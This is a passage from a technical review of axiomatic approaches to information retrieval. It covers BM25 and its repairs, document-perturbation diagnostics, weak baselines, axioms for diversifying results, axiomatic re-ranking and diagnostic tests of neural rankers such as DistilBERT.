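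PL2 shows more clearly how violating a constraint affects a ranking. Without a stop list, its MAP on the English collection fell from 0.4468 to 0.3159. Dolamic and Savoy traced losses of this kind to documents in which a common word is unusually scarce. One sports results article of 3,409 words contained "the" only once. Formulas of this family give higher scores for departures from the expected count in either direction, so the article ranked first for every query that included "the". This violates TFC1, which says that a document should never score higher for having fewer occurrences of a query word. Fang and colleagues had already derived this failure of PL2 analytically. A positive weight did not always prevent losses, though. On a Hindi collection with 45 queries, even the repaired BM25 dropped from 0.3087 to 0.2823 when stop words were kept.

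Verbose queries have become more common since then, because people and language models now send whole problem statements to search systems. In *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT*, Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that the treatment of query words again affects BM25's results on a benchmark of such queries. Damping repeated query words and giving rare words extra weight raised nDCG over the top ten documents from 0.137 to 0.148. The gain largely disappeared on five other benchmarks.

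Later accounts tend to claim more for the axioms than the 2004 and 2011 papers did. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025) describes them as guiding principles that help align a model's behaviour with what people expect of relevance. In their tutorial, Zhai and Fang proposed an "Axiomatic Relevance Hypothesis", under which a function that satisfies all the constraints will perform well and one that satisfies more of them will beat one that satisfies fewer. This treats necessary conditions as sufficient, and the 2011 results don't support it. The repaired BM25 satisfies all seven constraints unconditionally and Dirichlet only six, yet on short verbose queries Dirichlet equalled or beat the repaired BM25 in all seven collections, by up to 0.02. The evidence is much stronger for the narrower claim that a serious violation, such as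 a weight with the wrong sign, predicts where a formula will fail. Among formulas without such a fault, counting satisfied constraints did not reliably identify the better one. Fang and colleagues added experiments with artificially altered documents to their 2011 paper partly because algebra can't distinguish between formulas that satisfy the same constraints.

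## Repaired formulas and the trials that found little gain, 2005 to 2020

If a violated constraint indicates a fault in a ranking function, a function designed to satisfy the constraints should rank documents better. Fang and Zhai looked for such a function in *An Exploration of Axiomatic Approaches to Information Retrieval* (2005). They observed that existing functions needed heavy tuning on each new collection, and hoped the constraints could narrow the choice of formula enough to avoid this.

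### Searching for a function that obeys the constraints

Fang and Zhai defined a set of candidate formulas to search by describing how a score builds up word by word. A one-word document gets a positive weight if it matches a one-word query and a lower value if it doesn't. One rule then gives the change in score when a word is added to the query, and another gives the change when a word is added to the document. Word order doesn't matter in a bag of words, so the rules must produce the same total regardless of the order in which words are added.

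When Fang and Zhai rewrote pivoted normalisation, BM25 and Dirichlet in this form, the three formulas differed mainly in how the score changes as the document grows. They required that part to meet three conditions adapted from the 2004 constraints: adding query words raises the score (TF-LNC), adding other words lowers it (LNC1), and each repeat of a query word adds less than the one before (TFC2). They left out LNC2 and the 2004 version of TDC because they judged them not general enough. For pivoted normalisation, the conditions led them to a version in which s can't exceed 0.5, whereas the original allows any value up to 1.

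The conditions still left many formulas open, so Fang and Zhai also used data. They plotted how strongly a word's presence in a document went with relevance against the share of documents containing the word. One plot suggested the usual logarithmic IDF and another suggested a power of N/df. The best of their six new functions overall, F2-EXP, uses the power:

$$S(Q,D)=\sum_{t\in Q\cap D} c(t,Q)\left(\frac{N+1}{df(t)}\right)^{0.35}\frac{c(t,D)}{c(t,D)+s+s\,\frac{|D|}{avdl}}$$

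The last fraction is BM25's damped count with b fixed at 0.5 and k₁ equal to 2s. The search found a formula very close to one from 1994, but with a different weight for rare words. In the running example, "corrosion" counts 2.07 times as much as "bridge" under the new weight and 1.65 times as much under the logarithmic one.

At its best settings F2-EXP only matched the existing functions, but it was more stable when its free constant changed. Fang and Zhai ran each function with 12 random values of its constant and averaged the MAP of the three best runs and of the three worst. On long verbose queries from TREC-7, the best and worst averages were 0.224 and 0.212 for F2-EXP, 0.224 and 0.202 for Dirichlet, 0.215 and 0.161 for BM25 with the repaired IDF, and 0.196 and 0.077 for pivoted normalisation.

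This comparison is somewhat biased towards the new function. The function's free constant changes k₁ but not b, while the test of BM25 varied b, the strength of the length correction. Pivoted normalisation did badly partly because many of the random values of s were above 0.4, a range already advised against in the 2004 analysis. On the AP news articles, the repaired BM25 beat F2-EXP on three of the four query types at the best settings and on all four at the worst. Apache Lucene, an open-source search library, later included the 2005 functions among its scoring options.

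### Altering documents to expose a fault

For some functions, checking the constraints by algebra is too difficult. In 2011, Fang and colleagues added an experimental method that works on any function. They altered the documents of a test collection in a controlled way, kept the human relevance judgments, and measured the change in MAP.

Fang and colleagues' basic operators add or delete occurrences of a word or whole documents, and join documents together. Some of these changes could make the relevance judgments wrong, since a relevant document may stop being relevant if it loses its query words. They therefore used only changes that should preserve relevance, relying on the TREC rule that a document is relevant if any part of it is. A tester may add meaningless words to any document, join a document to copies of itself, or add query words to a document that is already relevant. Researchers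 now test reward models by altering answers in a similar way.

Each test applies a change in increasing amounts and plots MAP against the amount. The performance ratio is the area under that curve divided by the area under a flat line at the starting MAP. If MAP falls steadily from 0.20 to 0.10, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio above 1 means the change improved the ranking.

The tests cover length, noise and the balance between word counts and length. This selection shows averages over six collections with short keyword queries:

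| Change to the documents | Pivoted | BM25 | Dirichlet | PL2 | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make all equally long | 0.914 | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.864 | low |
| Exaggerate length differences | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.811 | 0.739 | high |
| Copy each the same number of times | 0.850 | 0.927 | 0.826 | 0.928 | high |
| Add meaningless words in proportion to length | 1 | 1 | 0.826 | 1 | high |
| Repeat one query word, proportionally | 0.827 | 0.881 | 0.875 | 0.932 | high |
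| Repeat all query words, proportionally | 0.793 | 0.897 | 0.870 | 0.932 | high |

A low ratio is desirable in the top row because a length correction has nothing to correct when documents are equally long. BM25 loses the most, which means it had been gaining the most from its correction.

Many results agreed with the algebra. Pivoted normalisation and Dirichlet, which satisfy LNC2 only under certain conditions, did worst when every document was lengthened by copying its text. When Fang and colleagues lengthened only the relevant documents this way, which should make them easier to find, the ratio was 2.09 for BM25 and 0.17 for pivoted normalisation. Surprisingly, PL2 had the best balance between word counts and length in most tests, although it satisfies none of the seven constraints unconditionally. Keyword queries seldom contain the common words on which it fails.

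Fang and colleagues also used the method for follow-up experiments. Dirichlet's MAP dropped suddenly once a document received more than about 1,000 extra copies of one query word. They first suspected its penalty on long documents, but the drop remained when they made all the documents equally long after adding the copies. They concluded that non-relevant documents that repeated a single query word were probably rising in the ranking, because Dirichlet depends more on total counts than on how many different query words a document contains.

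Some of their other conclusions rest on little evidence. They judged pivoted normalisation best for collections whose documents vary widely in length, but it scored only 0.829 to BM25's 0.822 and led in four of the six collections. If each method were equally likely to lead in any collection, a split at least this uneven would occur about 69% of the time.

Fang and colleagues used the diagnoses to modify pivoted normalisation and Dirichlet. They softened the length penalty by raising it to a power below 1, and replaced each formula's word-count part with a mixture of BM25's and Dirichlet's. With fixed constants, the modified pivoted function raised MAP on the web collection from 0.200 to 0.255, a gain of 28%. However, the original scored only 0.200 because it used the default s of 0.2. Tuning s alone raised the original's score to 0.288, and the modified function reached 0.314 when tuned.

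The gain over BM25 was much smaller. With every function tuned, the better of the two modified functions beat BM25 by 0.002 to 0.012 on eight collections, and it had two extra constants to tune. Fang and colleagues presented two of the collections as new tests because they hadn't used them for the diagnosis. But one of these, Robust04, has the same documents as TREC-7 and TREC-8 and includes their 100 queries. On the other, Robust05, the modifications raised pivoted normalisation from 0.200 to 0.204 and Dirichlet from 0.196 to 0.203.

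### Very long documents and BM25+

Lv and Zhai (2011), in *Lower-Bounding Term Frequency Normalization*, found a fault that remains even in the version of BM25 that satisfies all seven constraints. BM25 divides a word's count by a factor that grows with the document's length, so one occurrence of a query word in a very long document adds almost nothing to the score.

Suppose a 25,000-word report in the example collection, 50 times the average length, contains "bridge" and "corrosion" once each. With the repaired IDF and the factor (k₁ + 1) that Lv and Zhai include, BM25 gives the report a score of 0.40 for the query "bridge corrosion". A 500-word article that contains "bridge" once but not "corrosion" gets 3.22.

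Lv and Zhai wrote two new constraints to rule out such results. Under LB1, if two documents have equal scores and the query gains a word that only one of them contains, that document must now score higher, whatever its length. LB2 requires the first occurrence of one query word to raise a document's score more than a repeated occurrence of another, equally rare one. If two documents with equal scores both contain "computer" but not "virus", adding "virus" to one must raise its score more than adding a second "computer" to the other.

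BM25 always satisfies LB1 but violates LB2 when a document is long enough. In an average-length document, a second occurrence of a word raises the damped count from 0.455 to 0.625, a gain of 0.170. With k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75, the first occurrence of the other word adds less than this in any document longer than about 5.1 times the average. The general limit is

$$|D|<\left(\frac{2k_1+2}{k_1^2\,b}+1\right)avdl$$

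Dirichlet, by contrast, always satisfies LB2 but can violate LB1, because it penalizes long documents for every word in the query. Lv and Zhai also corrected an earlier conclusion by Fang and colleagues that PL2 satisfies TFC1 once it ignores common words. They showed that PL2's score for a word can become negative in a very long document, while a document without the word receives zero.

Their remedy for BM25 was to add a constant δ for every query word that the document contains:

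$$S(Q,D)=\sum_{t\in Q\cap D} c(t,Q)\left[\frac{(k_1+1)\,c(t,D)}{k_1\left(1-b+b\frac{|D|}{avdl}\right)+c(t,D)}+\delta\right]\ln\frac{N+1}{df(t)}$$

(This omits the damping of repeated query words.) The result, BM25+, satisfies LB2 at every length if δ is at least k₁/(k₁ + 2), or 0.375 when k₁ is 1.2. With δ = 1, which Lv and Zhai recommended, the 25,000-word report scores 8.92 and the short article 6.44.

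One mention of corrosion in 25,000 words may be incidental, so it isn't clear that the report should rank higher. Lv and Zhai therefore repeated the comparison of curves that Singhal and colleagues had made in 1996, using WT10G, a collection of 1.7 million web documents. BM25 returned very long documents much less often than their relevance warranted, and BM25+ reduced the gap.

They then compared the two functions on three web collections and one news collection, tuning the constants on half the queries and testing on the other half. With δ fixed at 1, MAP rose by 2.3% to 2.6% on the web collections for short queries and by 3.3% to 5.5% for verbose ones. On the news collection, the gains were 0.2% and 0.7%. The share of relevant documents among the first ten results rose in four of the eight comparisons and fell in three, so someone who reads only the first page would notice little difference.

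The length limit helps to explain this pattern. The table applies it to the best BM25 settings that Lv and Zhai report for two of the collections:

| Collection and queries | k₁ | b | LB2 fails beyond | BM25 | BM25+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WT10G (web), short | 1.0 | 0.3 | 14.3 × average length | 0.1879 | 0.1927 |
| WT10G (web), verbose | 2.0 | 0.6 | 3.5 × average length | 0.1745 | 0.1841 |
| Robust04 (news), short | 0.6 | 0.4 | 23.2 × average length | 0.2544 | 0.2548 |
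| Robust04 (news), verbose | 1.2 | 0.7 | 5.4 × average length | 0.2260 | 0.2275 |

Within each collection, the gain is larger where the limit is lower and more documents exceed it. News collections gain less in both cases because their document lengths vary less. Pivoted normalisation also fits this pattern, since its best values of s were so small that it rarely violated LB2, and adding a constant to it left MAP on WT10G practically unchanged.

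### The weak-baseline critique

By then, other researchers had begun to doubt whether gains of a few per cent were accumulating. In *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (2009), Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues collected the scores from 108 papers published at two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. Most of the papers reported an improvement over a baseline, an existing method used for comparison, but scores on the standard TREC collections showed no upward trend over the decade. Only three of the papers reported a score above that of the best automatic system originally submitted to TREC.

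This was because many researchers had chosen weak baselines. A freely available search engine that combined BM25 with query expansion scored 0.248 on TREC-7, higher than all but four of the results published since its release in 2005. In their fuller paper, *Improvements that don't add up* (2009), Armstrong and colleagues also tested whether gains from standard techniques accumulate, and found that they did on average, but not in every combination. Lin (2018) called the paper's conclusion "damning" and made the same criticism of newer neural methods.

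Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, found the claim of no progress too strong. The best TREC scores often came from systems that used the longest version of each query, while many later papers used only the title. When Kharazmi and colleagues compared only title queries, some papers had beaten the best TREC score on every collection they replotted. Their own experiments still supported the warning about baselines. They applied six methods for diversifying search results to 71 TREC runs and found that a significant gain over a weak run did not reliably predict a gain over a strong one, and that some strong runs got worse.

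The modified pivoted function's 28% gain is over a poorly tuned baseline, and tuning the original function removes most of it. Fang and colleagues published the tuned scores and those of BM25, so readers could check this.

### Two independent trials

In 2014, Trotman, Puurula and Burgess compared nine recent ranking functions in the same search engine (*Improvements to BM25 and Language Models Examined*). They tuned each function on 68 queries over 2.7 million Wikipedia articles (INEX 2009), then tested it with the same settings on 52 new queries over those articles (INEX 2010) and on nine TREC query sets. Their version of BM25 already avoided negative weights, so the comparison isolates the later refinements.

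| Test set | BM25 | BM25+ |
|---|---|---|
| INEX 2010 | 0.3460 | 0.3556 |
| TREC-3 | 0.2125 | 0.2059 |
| TREC-4 | 0.1496 | 0.1272 |
| TREC-7 | 0.1837 | 0.1888 |
| TREC-8 | 0.2112 | 0.2146 |
| TREC-8, web documents | 0.2631 | 0.2688 |

BM25+ did better than BM25 on six of the ten test sets and worse on four. On the web documents, its gain of 2.2% is close to the 2.4% that Lv and Zhai had found for short queries on the same collection. The 15% loss on TREC-4 is harder to reconcile with their results, because the queries there were full-sentence descriptions, for which Lv and Zhai had reported the largest gains. But Trotman and colleagues had tuned the functions on short titles, which gave a k₁ of 1.6 for BM25+ and 1.1 for BM25, so the loss may come from these settings rather than the added constant.

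No function was systematically best. A variant that calculates a separate k₁ for each word came first on five of the nine TREC sets but did worse than plain BM25 on INEX 2010. Stemming and feedback mattered more than the choice of function. Stemming treats forms such as "bridge" and "bridges" as one word. Feedback runs the query once, then adds characteristic words from the top results to the query. On INEX 2010, feedback raised BM25's score from 0.3460 to 0.3646, and adding stemming raised it to 0.3840. The combined gain was four times the gain from switching to BM25+.

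With both additions, BM25+ looked better than before, beating BM25 on seven of the ten sets, including TREC-4. Its margin on TREC-7 was 0.0215. However, Trotman and colleagues had tuned the feedback separately for each function. BM25 drew its extra words from the top 59 documents and BM25+ from the top two, so the added constant may not have caused the difference.

In 2020, Kamphuis and colleagues avoided this problem by giving eight variants of BM25 the same k₁ and b, and they found no significant differences between them. BM25+ and the original formula tied at 0.2526 on one news collection. On the other two, BM25+ scored 0.1931 and 0.2447, against 0.2094 and 0.2465 for the original. The first difference is a fall of 8%, yet it wasn't statistically significant, so the trial could also have missed gains as large as those Lv and Zhai reported. The trial included no web collections. With its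 settings, k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, BM25 violates LB2 only in documents more than 12.7 times the average length. The settings that Trotman and colleagues found for BM25 give almost the same limit, so BM25+ had little to repair in either trial.

In these results, axioms helped more when they were used to repair a fault than when they were used to refine a function that already behaved sensibly. Correcting BM25's negative IDF brought large gains on verbose queries, because the fault affected nearly every one of them. Most refinements to sensible functions gained about 0.01 or less, and they often helped on one collection but hurt on another. Tuning had already set the constants to values that made the remaining violations rare.

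### What an average can hide

Defenders of the axioms can answer that MAP is the wrong measure for rare faults. Fang and colleagues had argued from the start that functions with similar average scores may fail on different documents. *Axiomatic Thinking for Information Retrieval*, Hui Fang's resource page, presents analysis as a way to settle questions that otherwise look purely empirical. Trotman and colleagues also acknowledged that yes-or-no relevance judgments may be too coarse to show subtle changes in ranking.

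The arithmetic partly supports them. If a repair raises average precision from 0.1 to 0.6 on one query in a hundred, MAP rises by only 0.005, although the person who typed that query gets a far better result. BM25+ gained 0.0048 on the 100 short queries of WT10G. But that gain passed a signed-rank test, which depends on how consistently the queries improve, so it must have come from many small improvements rather than one large one. The argument that BM25+ protects against rare failures therefore depends on the length curves, which show that BM25 neglects very long documents. Neither Trotman and colleagues nor Kamphuis and colleagues broke down their results by document length, so their averages do not test this argument.

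## Retrieval axioms that disagree with each other, 2009 to 2021

The trials of BM25+ tested one refinement at a time, but a search engine has to meet many requirements at once. These can conflict even if each is reasonable on its own. The TDC of 2004 had a different problem, because it was too strong by itself. Some sets of axioms are incompatible, so no function can satisfy all of them. Others are compatible, like the seven constraints, which BM25 satisfies once its IDF is repaired. Even compatible axioms can imply opposite rankings of real documents when researchers loosen the strict conditions under which each one applies.

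### An impossibility theorem for diverse results

Someone who searches for "eclipse" may mean the astronomical event, a car or a programming tool. If a search engine fills its first page with results for the most likely meaning, people who meant something else won't find what they need there. Gollapudi and Sharma studied how to choose results that are relevant but also differ from one another in *An Axiomatic Approach for Result Diversification* (2009). Each document u has a relevance w(u), and each pair of documents has a distance d(u, v), which is larger when they are less similar. A function f scores every possible set of k documents, and the search engine shows the set with the highest score. Gollapudi and Sharma proposed eight axioms for f.

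| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Scale invariance | Multiplying all relevances and distances by the same number doesn't change the chosen set. |
| Consistency | Making the chosen documents more relevant and further apart, and reducing all other relevances and distances, doesn't change the chosen set. |
| Richness | With suitable relevances and distances, any set can be the single best one. |
| Stability | The best set of k + 1 documents contains the best set of k. |
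| Independence of irrelevant attributes | A set's score doesn't depend on the relevance of documents outside it or on the distances between them. |
| Monotonicity | Adding a document never lowers a set's score. |
| Strength of relevance | Large enough changes in a member's relevance change the set's score. |
| Strength of similarity | Large enough changes in a member's distances change the set's score. |

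Gollapudi and Sharma prove by contradiction that no function satisfies all eight axioms. By richness, there are relevances and distances for which the best set of every size is unique. By stability, the best set of k + 1 documents is the best set of k plus one more document, x, so adding x must give a strictly higher score than adding any other document, y. They then double the distance between y and each of the k documents, and halve every relevance and distance. This leaves y as far from those documents as before and halves all other values. They argue that scale invariance and consistency keep the same sets best, while the strength axioms reduce the scoring advantage of x over y. After enough repetitions the advantage is gone, so the best set is no longer unique, which is a contradiction.

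One step of this proof does not follow from the axioms as written. Consistency allows larger distances only between chosen documents, but the proof increases the distances between chosen documents and y, which is not chosen. The theorem may still be true, but the published proof doesn't establish it. Stability and consistency do conflict in the formulas that Gollapudi and Sharma examine next.

The max-sum formula gives up stability. It adds up the relevance of the chosen documents and the distances between them:

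$$f(S)=(k-1)\sum_{u\in S}w(u)+2\lambda\sum_{u,v\in S}d(u,v)$$

Here λ sets how much diversity counts relative to relevance. Suppose five documents are equally relevant. A and B are 10 apart, while C, D and E are each 9 from one another, and every other distance is 5. The best pair is A and B. The best three are C, D and E, whose distances add up to 27, while A and B with any third document total only 20. A user who asks for three results instead of two would therefore see none of the same documents. Finding the best set is also NP-hard, so no fast exact method is known for large collections, although a simple procedure gets within a factor of two of the best score if the distances obey the triangle inequality.

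The mono-objective formula satisfies stability but not consistency. It scores each document by its relevance plus λ times its average distance from all the other candidates, then selects the k documents with the highest scores. The selection is exact and fast, and a longer list always contains the shorter one. But the formula doesn't measure whether the chosen documents differ from each other. Two nearly identical pages about an unusual meaning of "eclipse" are both far from most candidates, so the list can include both.

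A third formula, max-min, adds the lowest relevance in the set to λ times the smallest distance. Gollapudi and Sharma report that it breaks stability and consistency. They missed a third axiom, monotonicity, which it breaks because adding a document can lower a minimum but never raise it.

In a test on 1,000 ambiguous titles from Wikipedia, each of the three formulas chose ten of the first 30 results from a commercial search engine. Results became more diverse for about 75% of the queries. Max-min covered the most meanings overall, although it satisfies the fewest axioms, and the mono-objective formula kept the results most relevant. The differences between the three were small.

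Gollapudi and Sharma present the theorem as a way to choose a formula by dropping the axiom the designer considers least important. Their examples show that this works for stability and consistency, but they give no formula that breaks only one of the other six axioms. *Axiomatic Foundations for Ranking Systems* (Altman and Tennenholtz, 2008) proves a related result, that no general rule for ranking web pages by their links can satisfy two basic requirements at once. The first is that a page with links from more highly ranked pages should rank higher. The second is that the order of two pages should depend only on how the pages linking to them compare in rank.

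### Turning axioms into votes

Most retrieval axioms compare two documents, so a program can apply them directly to a list of search results. Hagen, Völske and colleagues (2016), in *Axiomatic Result Re-Ranking*, used this to improve existing rankings without changing the formulas that produced them. An ordinary ranking function first retrieves a list. The method then applies 23 axioms to every pair of documents near the top. For each pair, an axiom either indicates which document should rank higher or doesn't apply. A weighted combination of these results produces the new order.

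In their original form, the axioms would seldom apply. TFC1, for example, requires two documents of the same length and a one-word query. Hagen and colleagues therefore loosened these conditions. In the version that later work adopted from them, TFC1 applies if the documents' lengths differ by no more than 10%. It adds up the occurrences of all the query words and favours the document with the higher total if the totals differ by at least 10%.

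The looser rule covers more pairs of documents, but it also conflicts with other rules. Suppose the query is "bridge corrosion", and one 500-word article contains "bridge" nine times and "corrosion" not at all, while a 520-word article contains each word four times. The original TFC1 does not apply, because the query has two words and the articles differ in length. The loosened version ranks the first article higher, because it contains nine occurrences of query words and the second contains eight. An axiom called AND, which favours documents that contain every query word, ranks the second article higher.

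With three documents, the axioms' votes can form a cycle. For example, the query "bridge corrosion Norway" might match three articles of nearly equal length, each containing all the query words. TFC1 favours articles with more occurrences of the query words in total. REG favours those with more occurrences of the query word least similar in meaning to the rest, here "Norway". PROX4 favours those in which the query words occur close together.

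| Article | Length | Query words in total | "Norway" | Other words within the closest grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 490 | 9 | 4 | 15 |
| C | 510 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

TFC1 gives the order A, B, C, REG gives B, C, A, and PROX4 gives C, A, B. Two of the three axioms place A above B, two place B above C, and two place C above A. Each axiom is consistent by itself, but no ranking agrees with all three majorities.

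Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, has long dealt with such cycles, and Hagen and colleagues took their methods for merging votes from it. *Axiomatic Re-Ranking for Argument Retrieval* (Heinrich, Vogel and colleagues, 2025) uses the same set-up and resolves conflicts with the KwikSort algorithm, which picks a document at random, puts those that beat it above and the others below, and repeats this within each group. In the example, the random pick determines which article comes first. Starting from A gives C, A, B, starting from B gives A, B, C, and starting from C gives B, C, A.

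Another way to break the cycle is to give each axiom a weight. A program can then add up the weights of the axioms behind each majority verdict and discard the verdict with the lowest total.

| Weights of TFC1, REG and PROX4 | A above B | B above C | C above A | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.55 | A, B, C |
| 0.25, 0.45, 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.75 | B, C, A |
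| 0.30, 0.25, 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | C, A, B |

In every row, the result is the order given by the axiom with the largest weight, even though that weight is less than half the total. The three axioms and the documents are the same throughout.

Hagen and colleagues also included an axiom called ORIG, which repeats the order of the original ranking. Its weight controls how easily the other axioms can overturn that order. If ORIG has a weight of 0.43 and three other axioms have 0.19 each, two of them together reach only 0.38, so a pair of documents changes places only when all three rank it the other way.

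### What re-ranking gained

Hagen and colleagues tested their method on 17 ranking functions with queries from the TREC web tracks of 2009 to 2014. Re-ranking improved almost all of them, and for many the gain was statistically significant. Unlike most refinements to BM25, these improvements came from combining many axioms with weights fitted to data. Some of the axioms were new and concerned how close together the query words occur, which depends on word positions that BM25 ignores.

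Results for individual axioms can differ from one set of queries to the next. Heinrich and colleagues re-ranked the top ten results of a Dirichlet system on a collection of about 360,000 debate texts, trying 38 established axioms one at a time. The AND axiom raised nDCG over the top five from 0.740 to 0.755 on the 2020 queries but lowered it from 0.652 to 0.630 on the 2021 queries. New axioms that compare the meaning of whole sentences with the query did better, reaching at best 0.813 in 2020 and 0.725 in 2021. None of the changes was statistically significant, so the reversal for AND may be noise. Still, a developer who set AND's weight from the 2020 results would have had good reason to make it positive, which would have slightly lowered nDCG on the 2021 queries.

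### Rebuilding rankings from axioms

By 2021, many of the best ranking functions were neural networks trained on examples of relevant and irrelevant texts. Nobody could check such functions with algebra, so some researchers built diagnostic datasets to test them on one axiom at a time. In *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Völske, Bondarenko and colleagues (2021) instead asked how much of a ranking they could reproduce by combining many axioms.

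They used 20 axioms, loosened in the same way. For each query they took up to 1,000 results and recorded every axiom's vote on all pairs within the top 20 and on 1% of the remaining pairs. They then trained a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, to predict from the votes alone which document the system had ranked higher. They measured success by fidelity, which *Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) defines as the degree to which an explanation replicates a model's decisions. Here it is the share of unseen pairs that the forest ordered as the system had. Guessing gives 0.5, and on randomly shuffled rankings the forest stayed below 0.52.

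The tests used 100 short queries on the news collection Robust04 and 100 longer ones on MS MARCO, a collection of 3.2 million web documents. The table shows the results of using a separate forest for each query.

| System | Type | Robust04 | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | classical | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| TF-IDF | classical | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| PL2 | classical | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| MP-COS | neural | 0.67 | – |
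| DRMM | neural | 0.68 | – |
| PACRR-DRMM | neural | 0.72 | – |
| BERT-3S | neural | – | 0.61 |
| DAI-MAXP | neural | – | 0.59 |

The forest reproduced the neural systems about as well as the classical ones, but this is limited support for the axioms because its accuracy on the classical systems was low. Although the axioms cover every part of BM25's formula, the forest got a quarter of BM25's pairs wrong on Robust04 and more than a third wrong on MS MARCO.

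Part of the reason is that some axioms rarely applied, even with the 10% allowance. On Robust04, only about 7% of pairs were close enough in length for the term frequency axioms to apply. LNC1 applied to 9%, three of the proximity axioms to 21% and LB1 to 36%. The others applied to at least 90%. Loosening the length condition further would make TFC1 apply to more pairs, but those pairs would not meet the equal-length assumption that originally justified it.

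In a second experiment, Völske and colleagues added the rankings of the other two classical systems as extra votes for each classical system, and fidelity rose above 0.99. Adding classical rankings improved fidelity only moderately for neural systems. This suggests that the classical formulas share information that the 20 axioms don't capture, and that neural systems also use information that neither the axioms nor the classical formulas capture.

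The forest reproduced the order of two documents well when their scores differed widely and poorly when their scores were close. This is partly expected, since a small difference means that the system barely distinguished the documents. But documents with similar scores are often neighbours in the ranking, and users notice the order of neighbours near the top. For the query "piracy", fidelity was between 0.74 and 0.87 for the three neural systems on Robust04. The assessors meant piracy at sea, but most of DRMM's first ten results were about copied software, music or television. The axioms agreed poorly with the order of those ten, and the high fidelity came from pairs further apart in the list.

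High fidelity also doesn't show that a system uses the properties the axioms describe. PL2 counts only exact matches with the query words. Yet when its scores for two documents differed by more than half the range, two of the three axioms most useful for reproducing its order favour words similar in meaning to the query words. Documents that repeat a query word presumably tend to contain related words too, so the forest could predict the order from either.

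### How much the weights decide

A list of axioms determines a ranking only where the axioms agree. Otherwise, the ranking depends on how the axioms are weighted. The weights come from data such as clicks and relevance judgments, so the result depends on those data as much as on the axioms. A reward model that combines several principles has the same problem.

The relation between the axioms and a neural system's ranking varied considerably from query to query, which suggests that no single set of weights would suit every query. When Völske and colleagues trained forests across all the queries, one for each of 24 ranges of score difference, fidelity fell from 0.68 to 0.61 for DRMM and from 0.67 to 0.59 for MP-COS. For BM25 it fell less, from 0.75 to 0.72.

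Training can reverse an axiom. Völske and colleagues adapted the DIV axiom from Gollapudi and Sharma's work on diversity into a rule that favours the document less similar to the query. DIV was among the most useful axioms for reproducing most of the systems. But classical formulas reward similarity to the query, so they concluded that the forest was probably ranking a document lower when DIV favoured it.

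## Neural rankers that break the axioms and rank better, 2019 to 2026

Fang and colleagues could work out when pivoted normalisation satisfies LNC2 because most of the formula cancels out when you compare a document with its copies. Neural rankers can't be simplified this way. DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language network BERT, scores a document against a query through many layers of arithmetic with 66 million learned weights, and each word's contribution depends on all the others. Nobody has a practical way to prove from the weights that such a network always obeys an axiom, so from 2019 researchers replaced proofs with tests on examples. Some of the best rankers failed many of the tests, which was a problem for the axioms.

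### Tests in place of proofs

In *An Axiomatic Approach to Diagnosing Neural IR Models* (2019), Rennings, Moraes and Hauff built one diagnostic dataset for each of four axioms. Each contains queries with pairs or triples of documents whose order the axiom dictates, and a ranker's score is the share of cases it orders correctly. The method needs no relevance judgments, so it works on almost any collection that comes with queries. The collection they used had 4,154 questions about 861 Wikipedia articles, which were split into 50,477 six-sentence passages.

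No pair or triple of passages in this collection met the original conditions of any of the four axioms, so Rennings and colleagues loosened them. Their TFC1 applies to questions of any length and to any two passages from the same article, as long as one passage contains every query word at least as often as the other and has more query word occurrences in total. This gave 3.5 million cases. Extending the axiom to longer questions and relaxing only the length condition would have given six cases. For LNC2, they created cases by joining two to four copies of a passage.

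The table shows results for two classical formulas and four neural rankers. Query likelihood is the Dirichlet formula, and M-TDC is the rule by Shi and colleagues that replaced the 2004 TDC.

| Ranker | MAP | TFC1 | TFC2 | M-TDC | LNC2 | LNC2, with copies in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Query likelihood | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
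| Duet | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| MatchPyramid | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| DRMM | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| aNMM | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

A score below 1 on these tests doesn't prove that a ranker violates the original axiom. BM25 provably satisfies TFC1 when its IDF weights are positive, yet it ordered only 73% of the TFC1 cases correctly. Rennings and colleagues suggest that the looser length condition may be responsible. That can't explain BM25's score of 0.80 on LNC2, where the copies are exact. Rennings and colleagues kept stop words in the questions, so BM25's negative weights for very common words are a more likely cause there.

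Rennings and colleagues expected rankers that obey the axioms to rank better. Across the six rankers, the correlation between MAP and the average axiom score was 0.44, but if the two were unrelated, six rankers would show a correlation at least that strong about 38% of the time. The best ranker, aNMM, scored below query likelihood on all four axioms. *ECIR 2019 Paper* (2019), a blog post about the work, proposes checking the expectation more directly by training networks to obey the axioms and seeing whether their rankings improve. Rosset, Mitra and colleagues were already training rankers this way in *An Axiomatic Approach to Regularizing Neural Ranking Models* (2019).

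### Nine axioms and DistilBERT

*Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics* (Câmara and Hauff, 2022; first presented in 2020) applied the method to a much stronger ranker. It used 3.2 million web documents and 372,206 queries, with about one relevant document per query. Query likelihood retrieved 100 documents for each query, and DistilBERT, trained on the same collection, reordered them after reading the first 512 tokens (words or word fragments) of each. Reordering raised nDCG from 0.2627 to 0.3633, a gain of 38%, and MRR from 0.3633 to 0.4537.

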